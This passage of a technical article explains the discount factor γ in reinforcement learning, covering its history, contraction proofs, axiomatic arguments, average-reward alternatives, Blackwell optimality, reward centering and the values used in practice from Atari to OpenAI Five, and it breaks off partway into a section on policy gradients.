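# The discount factor and discounted return in reinforcement learning

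## How discounting became the standard definition of return, 1950s to 1998

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number it receives after each action. An action can affect rewards much later, so the designer has to decide how much a reward a hundred steps away counts compared with one on the next step. Designers usually multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor (written γ, or gamma, and ranging from 0 to 1) once for each further step of delay.

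The notation here follows the field's main textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step t, the agent observes a state S_t, such as the position on a chess board or a robot's sensor readings, and chooses an action A_t. One step later, it receives a reward R_{t+1} and enters a new state S_{t+1}. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the process is called a Markov decision process.

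Sutton and Barto call a task episodic if it breaks into separate runs that each end, such as games of backgammon or trips through a maze. A continuing task, such as regulating a chemical plant, goes on without end or reset. Continuing tasks are the main reason the textbook definition of return includes discounting.

### From a plain sum to a weighted one

The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of the return, G_t, which is some function of the rewards that follow step t. In an episodic task with final step T, the simplest choice is to add them up:

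G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + R_{t+3} + … + R_T

In a continuing task T is infinite, and the sum can be infinite too. An agent that collects +1 on every step has an infinite return, and so does an agent that collects +2 on every step, so the return no longer tells the better policy from the worse. Sutton and Barto's remedy is the discounted return:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … = Σ_{k=0}^{∞} γ^k R_{t+k+1}

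As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, this sum is finite. A constant reward of 1 gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the stream of +1s is therefore worth 10 and the stream of +2s is worth 20, and the comparison works again. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the agent is myopic. One formula covers both kinds of task:

G_t = Σ_{k=t+1}^{T} γ^{k−t−1} R_k

Here T may be infinite or γ may be 1, but not both.

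The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. One of the textbook's exercises repeats a single decision forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 and then 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 and then 2. Always going left has a return of 1/(1−γ²) and always going right has a return of 2γ/(1−γ²), so left is better when γ is below 0.5, right is better when it is above 0.5, and the two are equal at 0.5. In another exercise, a robot receives +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, every escape has a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping sooner. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.66 for an escape on the fifth step and less than 0.01 for an escape on the fiftieth.

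Most of the theory rests on one property of this definition. Everything after the first term is γ times the return from the next step:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}

This makes returns easy to compute backwards from the end of an episode. If γ = 0.5 and the episode's rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, then G_5 = 0 because no rewards follow the last one. Then G_4 = 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, G_3 = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, G_2 = 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, G_1 = 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, and G_0 = −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2. The undiscounted sum of the same rewards is 12.

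The constant-reward sum 1/(1−γ) is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still count, called the effective horizon. The half-life, ln 0.5 / ln γ, is the number of steps in which a reward's weight falls by half.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight left after 100 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

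Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and a large enough one can matter at any distance. In all three rows, a reward at the horizon has a weight of 0.35 to 0.37, and rewards beyond it make up more than a third of the total from a constant stream.

Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that small changes in γ near 1 have large effects. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991, for example, adds over 10% to the value of a constant reward that never stops. Pitis also notes that γ depends on the length of the time step. With γ = 0.99, a robot that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds, while one that acts once a minute has an effective horizon of 100 minutes.

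### The Bellman equation, and why γ below 1 gives one answer

An agent cannot see its future rewards, so it works with expected values. The value function v_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. Taking expectations on both sides of the recursion gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv_π(s′)]

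In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that state s′ and reward r follow. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over all possible actions, next states and rewards. The formula for the highest values that any policy can reach uses a maximum over actions instead of an average.

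The value of square A in Sutton and Barto's grid example can be checked by hand. Leaving A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square four moves away. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to walk back to A and repeat the cycle. The agent then collects 10 every five steps, so the value v of A satisfies v = 10 + 0.9⁵v, which gives v = 24.4.

In larger problems, iterative policy evaluation starts with any guess at the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. To see why this works, suppose two guesses differ by at most e in any state. Updating both uses the same rewards and probabilities, so the rewards cancel and the new difference in each state is γ times an average of the old differences. That average is at most e, so the new guesses differ by at most γe. The same bound holds when a maximum over actions replaces the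 average, because the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest gap between matching entries.

If one of the two guesses is the true value function, the update leaves it unchanged, so each sweep through the states multiplies the other guess's error by at most γ. The solution is also unique, because the gap d between any two solutions would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, and d must then be zero when γ is below 1. Mathematicians call an update that shrinks the gap between any two guesses in this way a contraction.

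The guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1. Cutting the largest error by a factor of 1,000 can take about 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 690 at 0.99 and about 6,900 at 0.999. These worst-case figures assume that the environment's probabilities are known. An agent that has to learn from sampled experience has only slower, sublinear guarantees, even under good conditions, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Sutton and Barto note that the answer is also unique without discounting (γ = 1), provided that following the policy is certain to reach an end from every state.

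### Economics, games and control

Economists were using the same weights well before anyone applied them to machines. Histories usually start with Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which gives the present worth of an income flow x arriving at time t as U(x)e^{−πt}. Here U(x) is the utility of the income when it arrives, and π is a constant discount rate, not a policy. Each unit of delay multiplies the weight by e^{−π}, which is the γ of reinforcement learning, so a rate of 5% corresponds to a γ of about 0.951. Sutton and Barto call γ itself the "discount rate", so a rate of 0 in their sense means that only the next reward counts, whereas in Samuelson's it means no discounting.

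Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility on a scale finer than a ranking, not to explain how people weigh the future. Observing how someone spread spending over time was a means to that end, and the exponential weight was one of the assumptions that made the measurement possible. Samuelson also noted that the equations apply only to a person who decides at the beginning of the period how to allocate spending over the whole of it.

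The same mathematics also arose in game theory. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games in which two players move from state to state, and at every state one player wins what the other loses. After each pair of moves the game stops with some positive probability, and payoffs are not discounted. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), gives the argument in modern terms. If s is the smallest of these stopping probabilities and M the largest payoff on any step, the expected total cannot exceed M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. The update that computes the value of the game shrinks differences between value estimates by the factor 1−s, so the game has exactly one value from each starting state. This is the contraction argument for the Bellman equation, with 1−s in place of γ.

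Random stopping is equivalent to discounting by a constant factor when the stopping probability is the same everywhere. If a process continues with probability γ after each step, the chance that it is still running k steps later is γ^k. The expected undiscounted sum of the rewards collected before it stops therefore equals the expected discounted sum in a process that never stops, and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is the average number of rewards the agent collects. Shapley's scheme also lets the stopping probability vary with the state and the moves, so it is more general in this respect than the textbook return. A later paper, *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, covered games in which play never ends.

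Reinforcement learning took its formal framework from a third field, optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time. In Sutton and Barto's account, Bellman and others developed dynamic programming in the mid-1950s, a family of methods that solve control problems by solving the Bellman equation. Bellman introduced the Markov decision process in 1957, and in 1960 Ronald Howard devised policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and using them to improve the policy. For decades this work had little contact with research on trial-and-error learning. Sutton and Barto date the full merger of the two to Chris Watkins's 1989 work, which treated learning as solving a Markov decision process from experience. The first edition of their textbook followed in 1998. In 2019 Pitis described the expected sum of rewards, discounted at a constant rate per step, as the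 notion of optimal behaviour behind almost all analysis in the field.

Each of these sources suggests a different interpretation of γ. In Samuelson's setting, it expresses a time preference, meaning that the person being modeled would rather have a good thing sooner. In Shapley's, it describes the environment, so a machine with a 1% chance of breaking down permanently on each step has γ = 0.99 however patient its owner is. Sutton and Barto's reason for introducing it is closest to convenience, since they describe the discounted return as slightly more complex conceptually than a plain sum but much simpler mathematically.

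The formulas are the same in all three cases, but the reasons for choosing a particular γ differ. A breakdown rate can be estimated from data, and a preference can be learned by asking whoever sets the task. If γ is there only to keep the sums finite, there is no right value below 1, and any distortion it causes should be kept small.

### Why the weights are geometric

Other declining weights would also favour early rewards, but only the weights 1, γ, γ², … ensure that delaying two rewards equally never changes which one is preferred. Let w(d) be the weight of a reward at delay d, with w(0) = 1. The choice between a reward now and a bigger one a step later depends on the ratio w(1)/w(0). If both rewards are delayed by d more steps, the choice depends on w(d+1)/w(d). For the choice to stay the same whatever the sizes of the two rewards, this ratio must equal the same number γ at every d, so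 w(d) = γ^d.

Economists call the underlying condition stationarity. In Fievet's example, someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) made stationarity one of a few simple postulates about preferences over an endless future. Together with continuity and sensitivity, stationarity implies impatience, a preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for broad classes of consumption plans, so impatience need not be assumed separately. Pitis credits Koopmans with first deriving discounted additive utility from axioms.

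Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1+d) for a reward d steps away, violate stationarity, so an agent that uses them can change its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Suppose it can have a reward of 10 now or 15 two steps later. The 10 is worth 10 and the 15 is worth 15/3 = 5, so the agent prefers the 10. If both are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 15/13 ≈ 1.15, so it prefers the 15. The preference switches when the smaller reward is three steps away. The agent would therefore plan to wait for the 15, then abandon the plan as the 10 drew near, although it had learned nothing new. With geometric weights, the agent prefers the 15 at every distance if γ is above about 0.82, and the 10 at every distance if γ is below that.

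Hyperbolic weights also break the recursion. Moving one step closer multiplies the weight of a reward at delay 1 by 2 but the weight of a reward at delay 2 by only 1.5, so no single number converts the next step's return into its share of the present one, and the simple form of the Bellman equation no longer holds. The return can also be infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The case for geometric weights is about consistency, and it doesn't make them a good description of people. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue concluded in a 2002 review, which Pitis cites, that the discounted utility model has little empirical support as an account of human behaviour.

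But consistency does not require a constant γ. Pitis starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which says when preferences among gambles amount to maximising the average of some numerical utility. The important one among the other three is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two plans the same way just after acting as it did before. The utility before the action and the expected utility after it then represent the same preferences, so by expected utility theory the first must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the second. The constant serves as the reward and the multiplier as the discount factor, but the multiplier can vary with the state and action. It can even exceed 1 for some of them, as long as the weight on future rewards shrinks toward zero in the long run.

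Pitis gives the example of a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths, who can jump down to a lower path but never climb. Staying forever on the low path has utility 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. These utilities satisfy all seven axioms, yet no fixed γ reproduces them in a model with one state per path. Fitting rewards to the best course of action at γ = 0.9 gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. However, Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the right values. The errors affect only the ranking of the other policies, but an agent that never finds the best policy has to choose among those.

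Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reach a related result in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The four standard axioms guarantee some reward function, the change in utility that each new step brings, but that reward may depend on the entire history. To make it depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor specific to that step. This factor is the discount, which must lie between 0 and 1.

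The axioms exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to those that involve incomparable or incommensurable values, where no trade-off between two goods exists. For goals that satisfy the axioms, the preferences determine which kind of return is appropriate. A constant factor below 1 gives the discounted return, and a factor that repeatedly drops to 0 gives a series of episodes. A factor that is always 1 gives either a plain total or the average reward per step.

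## The case against discounting and the average-reward alternative, 1993 to 2026

In continuing tasks, a designer can compare policies by their average reward per step instead of their discounted return. This average stays finite and gives early and late rewards the same weight. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, Schwartz (1993) argued that researchers discounted rewards for reasons other than preference, and that they did not need to.

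Schwartz's algorithm, R-learning, adapts Watkins's Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves Q(S_t, A_t) part of the way towards R_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a). R-learning drops γ and subtracts a running estimate R̄ of the average reward, so its target is R_{t+1} − R̄ + max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a).

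Schwartz reported a great improvement over Q-learning in some simple cases. But Wan, Naik and Sutton point out in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that neither Schwartz nor Satinder Singh, who published related algorithms in 1994, proved that the estimates converge. In 2001 Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar published a similar algorithm, RVI Q-learning, with a convergence proof.

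A more basic objection concerns function approximation, which represents values or policies with a limited set of parameters, such as a neural network's, instead of a separate entry for every state. Sutton and Barto say that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan may have been the first to point out in print, in 1994, that discounting is a poor way to formulate problems that use function approximation. Sutton and Barto came to the same view shortly after the first edition of their textbook appeared, and the second edition has a section called "Deprecating the Discounted Setting".

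### Average reward and differential values

The average reward of a policy π is its long-run reward per step:

r(π) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) Σ_{t=1}^{h} E[R_t] = Σ_s μ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) r

Here μ_π(s) is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in state s. Sutton and Barto assume that this distribution exists for every policy and does not depend on the starting state. Under this assumption, which they call ergodicity, no early decision has a permanent effect.

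A single number for the whole policy does not tell the agent which state it would rather be in now. For that, Sutton and Barto use the differential return, which adds up how far each reward is above or below the average:

G_t = (R_{t+1} − r(π)) + (R_{t+2} − r(π)) + (R_{t+3} − r(π)) + …

The expected differential return from a state is that state's differential value. Differential values satisfy a Bellman equation that has no γ and replaces the reward r with r − r(π), where r(π) is the average reward under policy π.

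For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of three states, from A to B to C and back to A, and receives 3 for leaving A and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1. Starting from A, the running total of the differences between each reward and this average is 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and so on. This total never converges, so Sutton and Barto define the value in such cases by discounting the differences and letting γ approach 1. The result is the average of the running totals, which is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C.

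An agent can learn these values from experience with the differential temporal-difference error:

δ_t = R_{t+1} − R̄_t + v̂(S_{t+1}) − v̂(S_t)

Here v̂ is the agent's estimate of the differential value. If δ_t is positive, the step went better than expected, and the agent raises both v̂(S_t) and R̄. Updating R̄ with δ_t gives a steadier estimate than updating it with the raw difference R_{t+1} − R̄_t. In the ring, once all the estimates are correct, the raw difference keeps switching between 2 and −1, while δ_t is always 0.

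Sutton and Barto illustrate the method with a queue for 10 servers. On each step, the customer at the front offers to pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 with equal probability, and the agent accepts or rejects. Each busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step, so the servers can take at most 0.6 customers per step in the long run. The agent therefore has to turn many away, and accepting a customer who pays 1 may leave no server free for a later one who pays 8. After 2 million steps, a differential algorithm estimated the average reward at about 2.31 per step.

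### Why γ cannot change the ranking of policies

Sutton and Barto then ask whether an objective could keep discounting under function approximation. In the extreme case, all states look the same to the agent, and it has only a stream of rewards to go by. It could compute the discounted return from every step and average the results over a long time. This is the same as averaging the discounted values of the states, weighted by how often the policy visits them:

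J(π) = Σ_s μ_π(s) v_π(s)

Replacing v_π(s) with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation splits J into a reward part and a future part. The reward part is r(π), by definition, so:

J(π) = r(π) + γ Σ_{s′} v_π(s′) [Σ_s μ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) p(s′ | s, a)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability of being in s′ one step after a state drawn from μ_π. Since μ_π describes the long-run fractions of time, moving one step ahead leaves it unchanged, and the bracket equals μ_π(s′). The remaining sum is then J(π) again:

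J(π) = r(π) + γJ(π), so J(π) = r(π)/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so J ranks policies exactly as the average reward does, even at γ = 0. A less formal argument is that each reward has weight 1 in the return that starts with it, weight γ in the return that starts one step earlier, γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ) regardless of when the reward arrives.

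Sutton and Barto conclude that γ then changes from a parameter of the problem to a parameter of the solution method. Other weights with a finite sum would give the same result, but hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum.

### Why ordinary algorithms still depend on γ

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) show that Q-learning can fail to maximise average reward, depending on γ. Their example is a task with a single decision. Going left gives +1 at once, and going right gives +2 on the fifth step. If both paths loop back to the decision after five steps, left has an average reward of 0.2 and right has 0.4. But at the moment of choice, the next reward is worth 1 on the left and 2γ⁴ on the right, so an agent that maximises discounted value goes right only if γ is above about 0.841.

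At γ = 0.5, the value at the decision point is 1.03 for always going left and 0.13 for always going right. The average values over all the states each policy visits are 0.4 and 0.8, equal to r(π)/(1−γ). The ranking reverses because the right-hand policy spends most of its time closer to the +2 reward, in states with higher values. Q-learning compares actions from the agent's current state and accounts for their effect on later states only through discounted rewards. J also accounts for how often the policy visits each state, by weighting state values by μ_π.

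### Is discounted reinforcement learning an optimization problem?

Naik and colleagues go further and claim that, in continuing tasks, discounted reinforcement learning as usually formulated is not an optimization problem. An optimization problem needs an objective that gives each candidate a single number. The usual definition instead makes a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Comparing policies this way gives only a partial order, because one policy can be better from some states and worse from others.

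With a separate table entry for every state this does no harm, since some policy is always best everywhere. Function approximation can rule that policy out. Suppose the next state is X with probability 3/4 and Y with probability 1/4, whatever the agent does. Action a pays 1 in X and 0 in Y, and action b pays 0 in X and 1 in Y. The best policy chooses a in X and b in Y, but an agent whose parameters cannot separate the two states has to treat them alike. At γ = 0.5 its two deterministic options compare as follows:

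| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always b | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Neither policy is better from both states, so the usual definition does not pick one. The average reward clearly favours a.

One reply is to weight the starting states and maximise the expected discounted value from them. This gives each policy a single number, so it is a valid objective. Naik and colleagues reject it for endless tasks because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's lifetime, and the agent may never return to its starting states. In the example, an agent that starts in Y would choose b at γ = 0.5, although b earns a third as much in the long run.

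This objection is about which objective suits the task, so the paper's title overstates its argument. If a machine starts in a known condition and γ is its constant chance of surviving each step, discounted value from the start is the right objective. The objection is much stronger for a system that runs indefinitely. A designer who adds γ to such a system only to keep the sums finite also makes the first few hundred steps count for more than all the rest.

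Episodic tasks are unaffected because the total reward per episode is already an objective. However, Naik and colleagues argue that tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only".

Average reward does not solve every problem with function approximation. Sutton and Barto trace the difficulty to the loss of the policy improvement theorem. In the tabular case, this theorem guarantees that changing a policy to raise the value of one state does not make the overall policy worse. When states share parameters, a change made for one state alters behaviour in others. They concede that the guarantee is also missing for average reward and for episodic totals. Average reward makes the best representable policy well defined, but a method that learns action values may still fail to find it. Methods that adjust the policy's parameters directly have a comparable guarantee from the policy-gradient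 theorem.

### Blackwell optimality, and how close to 1 is close enough

Raising γ removes the conflict in both examples. In one, the agent goes right when γ is above 0.841. In the other, always choosing a is better from both X and Y when γ is above 2/3. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, also maximises average reward.

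The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies in that state are therefore either equal for every γ or cross only finitely often. There are also finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking in each state stays the same beyond some γ below 1.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one example, an agent chooses once among three actions and then reaches a state where every reward is 0. The actions have discounted returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but the third also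 has a return of 1 at exactly γ = 3/4, so an algorithm could return either action there. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. All three actions have an average reward of 0, which shows that average reward is unaffected by anything the agent gains or loses in a finite time. Blackwell optimality does account for these gains and losses, which is one reason that *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to language models.

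How high γ has to be depends on the length of the loops. If each loop in the two-choice task took 100 steps, with the +2 on the last, the threshold would rise from 0.841 to about 0.993. With 1,000 steps it would be about 0.9993. An agent that has not yet explored the right-hand loop does not know its length, so it cannot know what γ it needs.

Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound that holds for any finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely conservative. For two states, probabilities in multiples of 1/2 and rewards no larger than 1, it guarantees Blackwell optimality only once the effective horizon reaches about 800 billion steps. Linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time when the model is fully known, but a learning agent does not have that option.

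Some problems need a very long horizon. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tighten the known bounds and review earlier hard cases in which the required horizon, 1/(1−γ), grows on the order of 2^{n/3}, where n is the number of states. At 60 states that is about a million. The required horizon can grow much more slowly with n if the goal is only to maximise average reward. In deterministic problems with whole-number rewards no larger than W, a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough.

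### Reward centering

Many researchers set γ very close to 1 and use the result to approximate average reward. In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) found good reasons for this when values are linear in the parameters. As γ approaches 1, the values learned with discounting approach the differential values. The two methods also behave similarly during learning, provided that the constant term in the approximation is properly scaled. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggested that poor scaling, rather than discounting itself, might explain the advantages that earlier experiments had found for average-reward methods.

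Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, deal with that constant directly. They start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell's 1962 work:

v_π(s) = r(π)/(1−γ) + (differential value of s) + (an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1)

The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is better, but near γ = 1 it is much larger than the rest of the value. In the ring of three states, the discounted values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting 1/(1−0.99) = 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Without the subtraction, a learner has to estimate the 100 accurately in every state before it can detect differences of about 1.

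Centering means subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the agent learns from it. A running mean works as the estimate if the agent is learning about the policy it is following. If it learns about one policy while following another, as Q-learning does, the running mean converges to the wrong average. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate with the temporal-difference error instead.

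They tested Q-learning with and without centering on the queuing task, with 50 runs per setting. The typical size of the learned values was:

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at large discount factors, while the centered version kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward substantially changed the behaviour of ordinary Q-learning but made little difference to the centered version. The results were similar on control tasks with linear approximation and with neural networks.

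The choice of γ still matters with centering. Subtracting a constant from every reward in a continuing task shifts all values equally, so at γ = 0.8 a centered agent in the two-choice task still goes left. But centering makes a γ near 1 much easier to use, which removes one of the two obstacles to relying on Blackwell's result. The other obstacle, not knowing the threshold, matters less if γ = 1 itself works. The method does not carry over directly to episodic tasks. If an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal, centering turns all its rewards into 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer increases its return.

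### Learning without resets or second chances

*Reinforcement Learning for Discounted and Ergodic Control of Diffusion Processes* (Bayraktar, Kara and colleagues, 2026) extends the link between slight discounting and average reward to systems that move randomly in continuous time. It proves that, under certain stability conditions, a policy that is nearly optimal with slight enough discounting is also nearly optimal for average reward.

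Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, added a running average-reward estimate to soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robot control. They ran the modified algorithm on simulated robots without ending episodes. It performed about as well as the episodic version and was less sensitive to γ, especially when γ was near 1.

However, Farrahi and Mahmood first had to change the rewards. The one-legged Hopper robot normally receives 1 per step plus its forward speed, and a fall ends the episode. In the continuing version, a fall puts the robot back on its feet, so it could raise its average reward by repeatedly diving forward. They removed the constant reward and subtracted 500 for each fall. They also found that on an arm-reaching task, the agent usually learned much more slowly or failed when they stopped resetting the arm every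 50 steps, apparently because it explored too little, which a better objective does not fix.

Ergodicity is the most restrictive assumption in the average-reward theory, since it rules out mistakes that cannot be undone. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, observe that real systems often allow such mistakes, as when a robot descends a slope it cannot climb again. Their algorithm divides the states into regions within which the agent can always return to where it was. It learns the best average reward inside each region with RVI Q-learning, and then learns whether to stay there or leave for another. They prove that the algorithm finds a policy with the highest possible average reward from every state, although it requires advance knowledge of which states can lead to which.

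Yu and Heidt prove this for finite problems without function approximation. With approximation, irreversible choices bring back the difficulty that Naik and colleagues found in discounting. The average reward then depends on where the agent starts, so one representable policy can be better than another from some states and worse from others. Choosing between them again requires deciding how much each starting state counts.

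## How the discount factor is set in practice, 2013 to 2026

Despite these objections, most designers of deep reinforcement learning systems, which represent values or policies with neural networks, have kept a fixed γ below 1. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.99 and 0.995 as typical values and notes that γ often has nothing to do with the task. If the designer wants the highest undiscounted total, a γ below 1 is a choice about how to estimate values, and the best setting is whichever produces the best agent.

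### From Atari to Dota 2

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from raw pixels, using a variant of Q-learning. Agents of this kind usually learn with γ = 0.99, which gives later points less weight, although the game's final score counts all points equally. For example, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) used this value to train an agent on Pong. At eight screens per second, the agent's effective horizon of 100 screens was about 12 seconds.

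Designers can also change γ during training. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that raising γ gradually to its final value reduced the number of learning steps an Atari agent needed.

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale with OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted γ into a horizon in game time by dividing the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, by 1 − γ. They continued training a skilled agent, which had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ ≈ 0.9993), with several other horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains diminished.

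*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's γ as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.999841, which corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes, still well short of a full game. At this setting, a win 20,000 steps away has about 4% of its undiscounted weight, compared with less than a millionth at 0.9993. The agent could still learn at the lower setting because OpenAI also rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources.

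### Why a lower γ can help

Training with a lower γ gives less weight to the distant future, but it can produce a better policy even when the designer cares about that future. This is because the agent learns from limited data, and errors in its estimates accumulate over a long horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). In their setting, the agent estimates the environment's probabilities from n samples of each action in each state, then finds the best policy for the estimated model using a discount factor γ. The designer judges that policy by a higher discount factor, γ_eval. The loss from using this policy instead of the best one is at most the sum of a bias term and an estimation term.

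The bias term is the cost of planning with the wrong γ, even with a perfect model. If rewards lie between 0 and R, changing the discount factor from γ to γ_eval raises the value of any policy by between 0 and

R × [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)]

This is R times the difference between the two effective horizons. The change can therefore reverse the ranking of two policies only if their values differ by at most this amount, so the loss can't exceed it.

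The estimation term is the cost of the errors in the model. It shrinks with the square root of n and grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)². With R = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, the two terms change as follows:

| γ used for planning | Bias term | 1/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and a bias of 90 is close to the largest possible value of 100, so the bound is too loose for choosing a γ. It does explain why the best γ for planning tends to rise as the agent collects more data.

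In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) compare lowering γ to regularisation, which penalises extreme estimates so that a model does not fit the noise in its data. They prove that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the quantity the algorithm minimises.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let v(s) be the estimated value of the current state and v(s′) that of the next. With c = γ/γ_eval, the ordinary temporal-difference error can be rewritten as:

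r + γv(s′) − v(s) = c × [r/c + γ_eval v(s′) − v(s) − (1/c − 1)v(s)]

The brackets contain the error for the higher discount factor, with slightly larger rewards and one extra term. That term pulls v(s) towards zero, as a penalty on the square of v(s) would. For γ = 0.9 and γ_eval = 0.99, the pull is 0.1 times v(s). In experiments by Amit and colleagues, the benefit depended strongly on the data, including its amount and distribution.

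Value estimates are more reliable in some states than in others, so the best compromise may also vary by state. Wang and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose a γ between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. Their method beat a fixed γ of 0.99 on simulated control tasks. In a four-week trial with about a million users of a logistics platform, it increased orders per user at the same overall discount rate on prices.

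### The missing factor in policy-gradient code

Many algorithms, including the one that trained OpenAI Five, adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. In principle, they follow the gradient of an objective, which is the direction in which a small change in θ increases it fastest. For the expected discounted return from the start of an episode, J_γ, the gradient is:

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t Q_γ(S_t, A_t) ∇ln π(A_t|S_t)]

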